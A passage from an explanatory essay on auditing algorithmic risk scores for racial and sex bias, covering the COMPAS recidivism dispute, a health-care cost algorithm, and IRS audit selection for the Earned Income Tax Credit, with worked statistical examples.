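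which is the protected inputs' share of the gap in scores. The two columns will be close when protected inputs carry most of the gap and far apart when merit inputs do. The classifier for the Florida defendants also used age and prior offences, which probably account for most of that gap. Agreement therefore restates part of the gap in different units, and it would occur whatever had caused the protected inputs to receive their weights. The census rows have a further complication. The audit resets sex, race and age together, and a man's sex is already at the baseline, so the average shift of +7.5 points among men has to come from race or age.

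The individual shifts are still evidence of a cause in a narrow sense, because this software would have given this application a different score if certain inputs had been different. An auditor can verify that by running the software with both sets of inputs. But the shifts do not show what the applicant's education or hours would have been in another group. Barach acknowledges this limit and describes the method as "model based, not causal".

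How an audit classes its inputs matters as much here as how it classes paths does elsewhere. An auditor of the lift company's software would find no shifts for sex if employment breaks were listed as merit, but would find some if they were listed as a proxy for sex. In Barach's census test, correcting every decision that the reset had changed raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below four-fifths. The rest of the gap came through inputs such as education and working hours, which the audit had classed as merit.

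## COMPAS in Broward County: base rates, calibration and the threshold

Nabi and Shpitser's Florida records come from the best-known dispute about race and a predictive tool. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked how many of them faced new charges over the next two years. The scores came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, and its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), disagreed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to spur research on algorithmic fairness, and researchers were still reanalysing the data in 2026.

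### One table, two conclusions

Most defendants in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 people the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" label and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

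The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk label. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk label who had a new arrest. ProPublica's counts give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
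| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the labels were about equally predictive for both races, as the similar PPVs suggest. Other researchers defended the tool by showing that its scores were calibrated. Both sides' numbers were correct, so the dispute was about what to conclude from them about the model.

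### How base rates limit the error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are linked. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its members with a new arrest. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them as higher risk. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives

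FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the tool makes no false positive errors at all. The Broward counts give these values:

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
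| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| FPR (the product) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

Of the three factors, the difference in base rates contributes most to the gap in false positive rates. If Black defendants had the white base rate and their other two factors stayed the same, their false positive rate would fall from 45% to 27%. If white defendants had the Black base rate, theirs would rise from 23% to 38%. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups.

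This is only arithmetic, because a real change in the base rate would probably change the other two factors too. The formula also holds for any table of labels and outcomes, including one from a tool designed to inflate Black defendants' scores. So although it proves that a gap in error rates can arise without a biased model, it can't show that this gap did.

Equalising the error rates would have created a different disparity. If the tool's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, 70% of Black defendants with a higher-risk label would have had a new arrest, compared with 59% of white defendants. A judge would then have had reason to read the same label differently depending on race. If Northpointe had instead kept the PPV at 59% for both groups and matched only the false positive rate to that of white defendants, the tool would have missed about 68% of the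 Black defendants who went on to a new arrest, up from 28%.

Chouldechova argues that the gap in error rates can cause harm. If a court gave the maximum penalty to everyone labelled higher risk and the minimum to everyone else, and the two differed by a year, then among people with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more than white defendants on average. The gap in false positive rates also remained among people with few prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours.

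Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, which needs no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, people with a score of 30% have a new arrest 30% of the time, and likewise for every other score (calibration).
- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
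- People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A method can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. To see why, let u be the average score of people with a new arrest and v the average score of people without one. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, which rearranges to p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × v

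The other two conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. A higher p increases the left side and decreases the right, so the equation can hold for two different base rates only if 1 − u and v are both zero. Everyone who will be arrested again must then score 100%, and everyone else 0%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS was far from perfect: ProPublica estimated that it ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time. The theorem also applies to judges who estimate risk without software, so replacing COMPAS with a person would not remove the conflict.

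### What error rates can and cannot reveal

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. A court that detains everyone above a certain risk applies the same standard to all. Whether it treats the groups equally depends on what happens to people near the cut-off, but the false positive rate also counts people far from the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is distributed in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

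The two researchers fitted their own model of violent reoffending to the Broward data, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. The model was about equally good at ranking defendants of each race, but a single cut-off at 25% risk gave Black defendants a much higher false positive rate. The least harmful way to equalise the rates was to set the cut-off at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, which held white defendants to a stricter standard. Making the scores of Black defendants less accurate, until they were barely better than random, would also have equalised the rates but would not have been an improvement.

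The false positive rate can also change without any change in the tool or its decisions. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend and the court detains 450 of them. Police then begin arresting Black people for minor drug offences. This adds 500 low-risk defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 45% to 30% (450 of 1,500) because more people have entered the process, even though the new policy has only done harm.

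However, Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument does not rule out a fault in COMPAS, because they assume that a court knows each defendant's true risk or can estimate it well. If the scores are distorted, applying the same cut-off to everyone carries the distortion into the decisions.

### Calibrated scores can still discriminate

Calibration, the usual defence of COMPAS, cannot show that a model does not discriminate. In a lending example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants bases its scores on postcode alone and ignores everything else it knows about them. Those scores can still be calibrated.

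Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a bank loan. 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white applicants live in Eastside, and the rest live in Westside. Applicants with a clean credit record default 5% of the time and the others 35%, whatever their race. Half the applicants in Eastside and 80% in Westside have clean records, in both racial groups. The default rate is therefore 20% in Eastside and 11% in Westside. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted risk is below 15%.

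| What the score uses | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 200 | 800 | Yes |
| Credit record | 560 | 740 | Yes |

Both scores pass the calibration test, because people with the same score default equally often whatever their race. But the gap in approval rates is 60 percentage points with the neighbourhood score and 18 with the credit record. The extra 42 points come from the bank's decision to ignore credit records. It refuses 400 Black applicants in Eastside who have clean records, and loses money by doing so. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A careless developer could produce the same result by leaving out a useful input.

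A court could discriminate in a similar way by ignoring individual differences within one group. Using the Broward figures for violent offences, it could give every white defendant a score of 12%, the white average. The score would be calibrated, since 12% of white defendants are arrested for a new violent offence, and with a cut-off of 25% the court would detain none of them. It would still detain black defendants whose individual scores were above 25%.

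Calibration compares people with the same score, so it cannot detect differences between people that the score ignores. To detect them, an analyst has to add the missing information and see how the decisions change. Northpointe's evidence shows that its labels meant roughly the same thing for both races. It doesn't show that the company used its information well, or that another tool of similar accuracy would have left as large a gap.

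COMPAS scores were miscalibrated by gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven had a new arrest less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A court using the same cut-off for both would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. ProPublica reported that Northpointe offered a separate test for women but that Broward County did not use it. This disparity is much easier to attribute than the racial one because the county had an alternative and chose not to adopt it.

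### Rearrest depends on the police

All of these figures treat a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova points out that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI. Many people with no recorded new arrest may therefore have reoffended. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates, the error rates and calibration can all be misleading.

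Unequal arrest rates could account for the entire gap in recorded reoffending. Suppose 60% of defendants in each group reoffend, but police arrest 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. A score that predicted arrests accurately on average would rate Black defendants as riskier, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. It would also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrest records.

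The arrest rates in that example are invented, and the evidence on real arrest rates varies by type of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research finding that police are substantially more likely to arrest minority drug offenders than white ones. For violent crime, they cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested matched the mix that victims described. The difference between 21% and 12% in new violent arrests is therefore harder to explain by policing than the difference in all new arrests. But that difference doesn't show the earlier causes of violence, and the general COMPAS score predicts arrests of every kind.

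The model also uses arrest records as inputs. If a Black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often but police have arrested the Black defendant more, the model may rate him as riskier. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers can correct this by letting the model weight prior arrests differently for each race, provided they measure the outcome accurately. If the outcome is new arrests, and those are distorted in the same way, the model cannot learn the correction from them.

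Whether a racial difference appears within a COMPAS risk category also depends on the length of follow-up. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how long Black and white defendants in the same category went before a new arrest. They shuffled the race labels within each category many times to see how large a difference chance could produce. They found no significant difference over short periods, but a difference became detectable among low-risk defendants after about nine months. It persisted when they compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale.

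ProPublica's table also shows a difference in this direction, with 35% of low-risk Black defendants and 29% of low-risk white defendants arrested again within two years. The low-risk label might therefore seem equally predictive for both groups after six months but not after two years. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and social support may explain the later difference. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could also produce it, and their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

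### What the threshold adds

The cut-off determines which predictions count as errors, but it can also create most of a disparity by itself. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides a disparity in decisions into a part inherited from the outcome the model predicts and a part that thresholding adds.

In their example, human recruiters have hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A company trains a model on these decisions, with sex as the only input. The most accurate model gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which means every man and no women. The gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100, although the scores match the past hiring rates.

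The "margin complement" measures how much the threshold changes each person's result:

margin complement = decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) − score

Thresholding changes the value by 1 − 0.51 = +0.49 for each man and by 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. These changes differ by 0.98, so thresholding accounts for 98 of the 100 points in the gap and the score for the other 2. Plečko and Bareinboim call this bias amplification. Thresholding can also remove a gap. If every woman scored 0.6 and every man 0.9, the company would hire everyone.

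A decision always equals the score plus the margin complement, so the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the decision each split into those two parts. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the effects on the best possible score equal the effects on the real outcome if there are no hidden common causes. Under those conditions, the score adds no disparity, and any disparity beyond that in the real outcome comes from the threshold.

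The hiring example is extreme because the model's only input is the applicant's sex. With more inputs, scores would vary within each sex and the threshold would usually have a smaller effect. The baseline is also unusual, because using the score without a threshold would mean a lottery in which each woman had a 49% chance of a job and each man a 51% chance. Few employers hire this way, so the 98 points do not measure the harm relative to another realistic use of the model. They do matter if the company is replacing its recruiters, who did hire 49% of women.

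Plečko and Bareinboim use the division to refine business necessity, the exception in disparate impact law for practices an employer can justify. They propose that regulators choose between a weak and a strong version. At the lift company, 8 points of the interview gap between disabled and other applicants arose through employment breaks. Suppose breaks account for only a 4-point gap in the share who stay for two years, and a court accepts breaks as relevant to the job. Under weak business necessity, the company could keep the 4 points that reflect the gap in who stays but would have to remove the 4 that the threshold added. Under strong business necessity, it could keep all 8. If the court rejected the use of breaks, the company would have to remove all 8.

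Judging necessity also requires knowing what the business would lose without the characteristic. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2025) calculate how much accuracy a model loses when its developer removes the effect of the protected attribute along each path.

### Did race directly affect the scores?

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim also apply their method to COMPAS, comparing white defendants with all others. They treat age and sex as common causes, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. They find no statistically significant direct effect of race on reoffending, but a significant direct effect on Northpointe's prediction. Thresholding also contributes to the disparity along the direct, indirect and spurious paths. In their hypothetical case, a court has accepted the indirect and spurious effects as necessary,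 so only the direct effect counts as a violation.

This is a more specific accusation than ProPublica's. If it is correct, the tool added a racial difference that was not in the outcome, and base rates cannot explain it. Earlier regressions had found something similar. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk label after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes, the charge and later reoffending. Chouldechova looked only at people with no new arrest and found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, or 1.72 times after similar adjustments.

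All three analyses are limited because the public data do not contain defendants' full answers to the questionnaire. Suppose one question asks whether the defendant has moved house in the past year, and a yes adds one point to the score. Suppose also that, among defendants with the same age, sex and criminal record, 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants say yes. Black defendants would then score 0.2 points higher on average, even though the software would treat any two people with the same answers identically. An analyst who had the answers would call this difference an indirect effect of race through housing, but an analyst without them would call it a direct effect.

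The more answers the score uses, the more room there is for this error. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite an estimate of 137 inputs, but they also cite Equivant's statement that its pretrial risk score uses only six and that the other answers concern defendants' needs. If six is right, fewer missing inputs could cause this error, though even one could matter if it differed enough by race. Crude adjustment could also leave a false direct effect. ProPublica's regression put defendants into three age bands, so any age difference between Black and white defendants within a band could appear as an effect of race.

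The comparison with actual reoffending helps to some extent. If moving house increased the risk of a new arrest as much as it increased the score, there should be a similar unexplained racial difference in arrests. Plečko and Bareinboim found no significant difference in arrests. One explanation is that the tool gives too much weight to something associated with race, which would be a fault in the model itself even if race was not an input. Another is that the outcome data are too noisy. Whether someone is arrested again depends heavily on chance, whereas software calculates the score from fixed answers, so an effect of the same size is easier to detect in the score. Establishing that the two effects differ would require a test of the difference itself, not just a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other.

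ProPublica's table seems to conflict with the idea that the tool overrated Black defendants. If it had, Black defendants should have had fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same label, but they had slightly more. The two can be reconciled, because Plečko and Bareinboim also found that the indirect effect of race, through criminal history and the charge, was smaller in the prediction than in reoffending. A tool that gave too little weight to criminal history and too much to something else associated with race could be roughly calibrated overall, and checking its calibration would then not reveal the problem.

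Later work has not settled the matter. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) allow for hidden common causes. They find the causal diagrams that fit the data, discard those that contradict background knowledge, and calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. They report that being African-American rather than of another race has a positive effect on the COMPAS score, but describe this effect as spurious. This does not necessarily rule out a direct effect, and the comparison groups differ from those in *Mind the Gap*. Still, the two analyses share an author and a dataset but emphasise different paths, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the causal assumptions.

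*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports racial bias of 12% to 19% in the COMPAS data after controlling for the other variables, and argues that the evidence is causal because three methods found the bias. But all three methods use the same recorded variables, so their agreement does not address the missing answers. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the causal diagram by repeating its audit across many possible diagrams. It could measure bias with high confidence after ruling out diagrams in which other variables cause race, age or sex. However, it audited new classifiers trained on the Broward data, not Northpointe's scores.

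The evidence for a direct effect is therefore suggestive but weak. Equivant could make a much more convincing test possible by releasing the inputs behind each score or letting an independent auditor rerun the software on the original answers. If race is an input, the auditor could alter it and see whether the scores change. Otherwise, the auditor could find which answers produce the unexplained difference and check whether they predict new arrests well enough to justify their weight.

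## Health-care and tax-audit risk scores: the choice of what to predict

Researchers who studied COMPAS lacked the full inputs to its scores. Researchers had the inputs for two other US systems, one used to select patients for extra medical care and the other to select tax returns for audit. They also knew or could simulate the target, meaning what each system was built to predict, and had separate evidence of which patients or returns should have been selected. Neither system uses race as an input, and in both cases the researchers traced much of a racial disparity to the choice of target.

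### A health score that predicts cost

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

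The software scored patients each year from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Diagnosis counts can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but measurements of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score.

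The software was nevertheless good at predicting its target, each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Like COMPAS, the score was roughly calibrated for the quantity it predicted, but calibration does not show whether that was the right quantity to predict.

Cost was a poor stand-in for illness because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, with lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black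 patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

Selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients were sicker on average, and they made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile but 12% of the sample. This means the software flagged them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. By the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule, white patients would have been the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.63.

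The researchers simulated a correction to see how far the score was from treating equally ill people alike. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation is a poor forecast of what better software would do, because it used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance, and never swapped in a sicker white patient.

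### Retraining on a different target

A more realistic test is to train new models that differ only in their target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three such models on the same patients, with the same inputs and method. They then compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using a third of the data held back from training.

| Target | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
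|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The calculation is simple:

effect of the target = result with target 1 − result with target 2

The people, inputs, training method and number selected must stay the same when the prediction target changes. Here the effect of the change is 12.6 percentage points, and nothing else in the experiment could have caused it. When avoidable cost is the alternative target, the effect is 6.9 points.

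These were the researchers' own models, but the manufacturer ran a similar test on its product. It first repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

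Doctors could have corrected the score when deciding whom to enrol, but they seem to have done little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, keeping the band's real enrolment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. Chance could easily explain a difference that small (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, so there was room for a larger correction. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended, so doctors' judgement may not explain even the small difference.

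### Estimating race from names and addresses

Unlike the hospital, which had asked its patients for their race, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not collect taxpayers' race, so researchers have to estimate it before they can measure racial disparities in audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated taxpayers' race for 148 million tax returns for 2014. A first version appeared in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

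Their method starts from the share of all taxpayers who are Black and adjusts it for a person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 12% of taxpayers are Black, which means odds of 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136. Suppose also that one taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, that her surname is three times as common, and that Black people are 2.5 times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are then

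0.136 × 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 2.05

which is a probability of 67%. Multiplying in this way assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That is probably false, but the researchers got similar results from neighbourhood alone.

They used these probabilities to estimate the audit gap in two ways. The weighted estimate counts the woman above as 67% of a Black taxpayer and 33% of a non-Black taxpayer. The regression estimate fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compares the line's value at 100% with its value at 0%. If Y is 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 otherwise, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, and b is the estimated probability of being Black, then in a large sample

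weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same b. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher b more often. If both are positive and the probabilities are accurate, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

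For example, suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black. In the first, the IRS audits 4% of Black residents and 2% of other residents. In the second, it audits 3% and 1%. Across both neighbourhoods, the true gap between the audit rates of Black and other residents is 2.6 percentage points. An analyst who knows only each neighbourhood's racial mix and overall audit rate gets a weighted estimate of 1.3 points and a regression estimate of 3.7.

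Elzayn and colleagues checked the signs of the covariances by matching 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both covariances were positive. The national estimates of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large when the IRS audits only about 0.5% of all returns. In relative terms, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

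### Ruling out other explanations

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. The difference in claim rates could explain only part of the racial disparity in audits, because audit rates also differ among claimants. By the weighted estimate, they were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for non-Black claimants.

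The share of the overall gap that arises among claimants depends on how it is calculated. The gap among claimants is about 1.95 points, and about 32% of Black taxpayers and 17% of non-Black taxpayers claim the credit. Multiplying 1.95 by the Black claim rate gives 0.63 points, or 78% of the overall gap, while using the non-Black rate gives 0.34 points, or 41%. Elzayn and colleagues prefer a calculation that uses both groups' claim rates and gives 70% to 73%. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, cites 78% in *Tax Enforcement* (2024).

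Examiners' prejudice cannot explain most of the gap among claimants, because 78.5% of it came from a programme in which software selects returns without human review. This programme, called the Dependent Database, applies rules and risk scores, and it selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. Differences in income, family type and use of a tax preparer explain only part of the gap, which fell from 1.96 to 1.42 points when the researchers compared claimants who were alike in all three.

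Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the IRS also audited them more often than non-Black claimants who had underreported similar amounts. However, the IRS audits fewer than 1.5% of claimants, so the disparity in audit rates could still depend mainly on the few who underreported the most.

Ordinary audit records cannot settle this, because the IRS learns what is wrong with a return only by auditing it. But the agency also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line for research. Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC claimants in that sample as the whole population and selected 1.45% of them, the real audit rate, under each of four rules. Two rules used the errors that the research audits had found, and the other two used predictions from models trained on information available before an audit.

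| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 points |
| Most underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 points |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 points |
| Largest overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 points |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 points |

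If the IRS had aimed to find the most underreported tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. Selecting returns by predicted underreporting also led to fewer audits of Black claimants, so the need to rely on predictions doesn't explain the actual gap. When the model predicted overclaimed credits instead, Black claimants were audited more often than others. The gap differed by three percentage points between the two predictive models, although the returns, the type of model and the number of audits were the same.

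The reversal happens because predicting each target prioritises different errors. Some claimants hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC. They owe the most tax and are disproportionately non-Black. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, so a model that predicts only overclaimed credits gives these people lower priority. It gives higher priority to returns that claim a child who doesn't qualify, an error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The credit rules may contribute to that difference, because people generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

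The simulation is strong evidence about how the choice of target affects audits, but weaker evidence about the real system because the IRS keeps its selection models confidential. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits, and actual audits were much more closely associated with predicted credit overclaims than with predicted underreporting. These facts, and the similar racial gaps in the simulation and in actual audits, make the credit target a convincing explanation for much of the disparity.

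Retraining a model to predict a different target requires a trustworthy record of that target. In the tax case, random audits supplied one. Broward County has no such record of the crimes that defendants committed without being arrested, so nobody can retrain a COMPAS-like model on actual offending.

### Dollars owed or any error

In the first version of the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) also pointed to a different design choice, reporting that trying to minimise the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct, tended to increase audits of Black taxpayers. A model that predicted whether there was any underreporting selected Black claimants more often than others, while a model that predicted the amount selected them less often, according to the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing. Smith, quoted by SIEPR, the Stanford institute that released the paper, explained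 that lower-income people have less opportunity to underreport large sums. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues had already studied how the same choice affects audits at different income levels.

The 2024 version withdrew this as an explanation for the gap. Predicting whether the error exceeded $100 still produced a larger Black–non-Black gap than predicting dollars for total underreporting, but a smaller one for overclaimed credits. Since the IRS focuses on credits, switching from dollars to the $100 threshold would have narrowed the gap. The effect of one design choice can therefore depend on another that the experiment holds fixed, so researchers need to start from the settings the real system uses.

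### Errors in predicting the target

The target does not explain everything. Even with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 points, but the model that had to predict overclaims produced a gap of 1.75. To explain the extra 0.67 points, let c be the share of a group that a perfect ranking would select, π the share of everyone else that the model selects by mistake, and ν the share of the right people that it misses. With B for Black claimants and N for the others,

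extra gap = (1 − c_N)(π_B − π_N) + c_N(ν_N − ν_B) − (c_B − c_N)(ν_B + π_B)

In percentage points, this is 1.333 + 0.132 − 0.796 = 0.669. Most of the increase comes from mistaken selections, which affected 2.2% of the Black claimants whom a perfect ranking would not have selected and 0.9% of the non-Black ones. The last term is negative because errors of either kind reduce the difference that a perfect ranking would produce.

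Missing records may be one cause of the audit gap in the real system. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's social security number was missing for 54% of Black claimants and 37% of others, while the mother's was missing about equally often in both groups. This would make it harder to confirm that a Black father qualifies, and the audit gap was especially large among unmarried men with dependents. In another simulation, the researchers removed six inputs strongly associated with race. The model detected about as much underreporting as before, and the gap was substantially smaller.

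Audit results can also mislead. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Elzayn and colleagues note that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean the claim was wrong. According to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, the GAO warned that planning audits from past results could lead the IRS to select the kinds of returns whose filers don't reply. The GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the no-change rate without non-response cases. The GAO still listed this recommendation as open in January 2025, when the IRS said it would include the new rates in a review that June.

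### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was considering whether to optimise "on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". A change of this kind, selecting returns by total underreporting, would make EITC audits about ten times as expensive, because the share involving returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of those returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term.

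The IRS (2023) announced different measures that September. It would substantially reduce postal audits of refundable credits, change how its risk scores used information about where children live, and pilot two other ways of selecting EITC returns. It said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. Werfel added in his *Prepared Remarks* (2023) that the agency would use estimated race only to analyse past audits, never to choose whom to audit.

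Reducing the number of audits and changing the target have different effects. If the IRS dropped half of its EITC audits at random, the audit rates of 3.00% and 1.04% would fall to 1.50% and 0.52%. The gap would halve, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited. The change to the risk scores addresses prediction errors, which the simulations suggest contribute less to the disparity than the target does.

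Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the changes worked. Werfel said in May 2024 that the agency had dramatically reduced these audits (Fortune, 2024). The pilots' results were still pending that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024). In May 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) recommended that the IRS define measures of its success in reducing the disparity, and the agency agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year (TIGTA, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations*, 2025). Without audit rates by race from before and after the changes, nobody can attribute an improvement to any one of them.

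### Does the target belong to the model?

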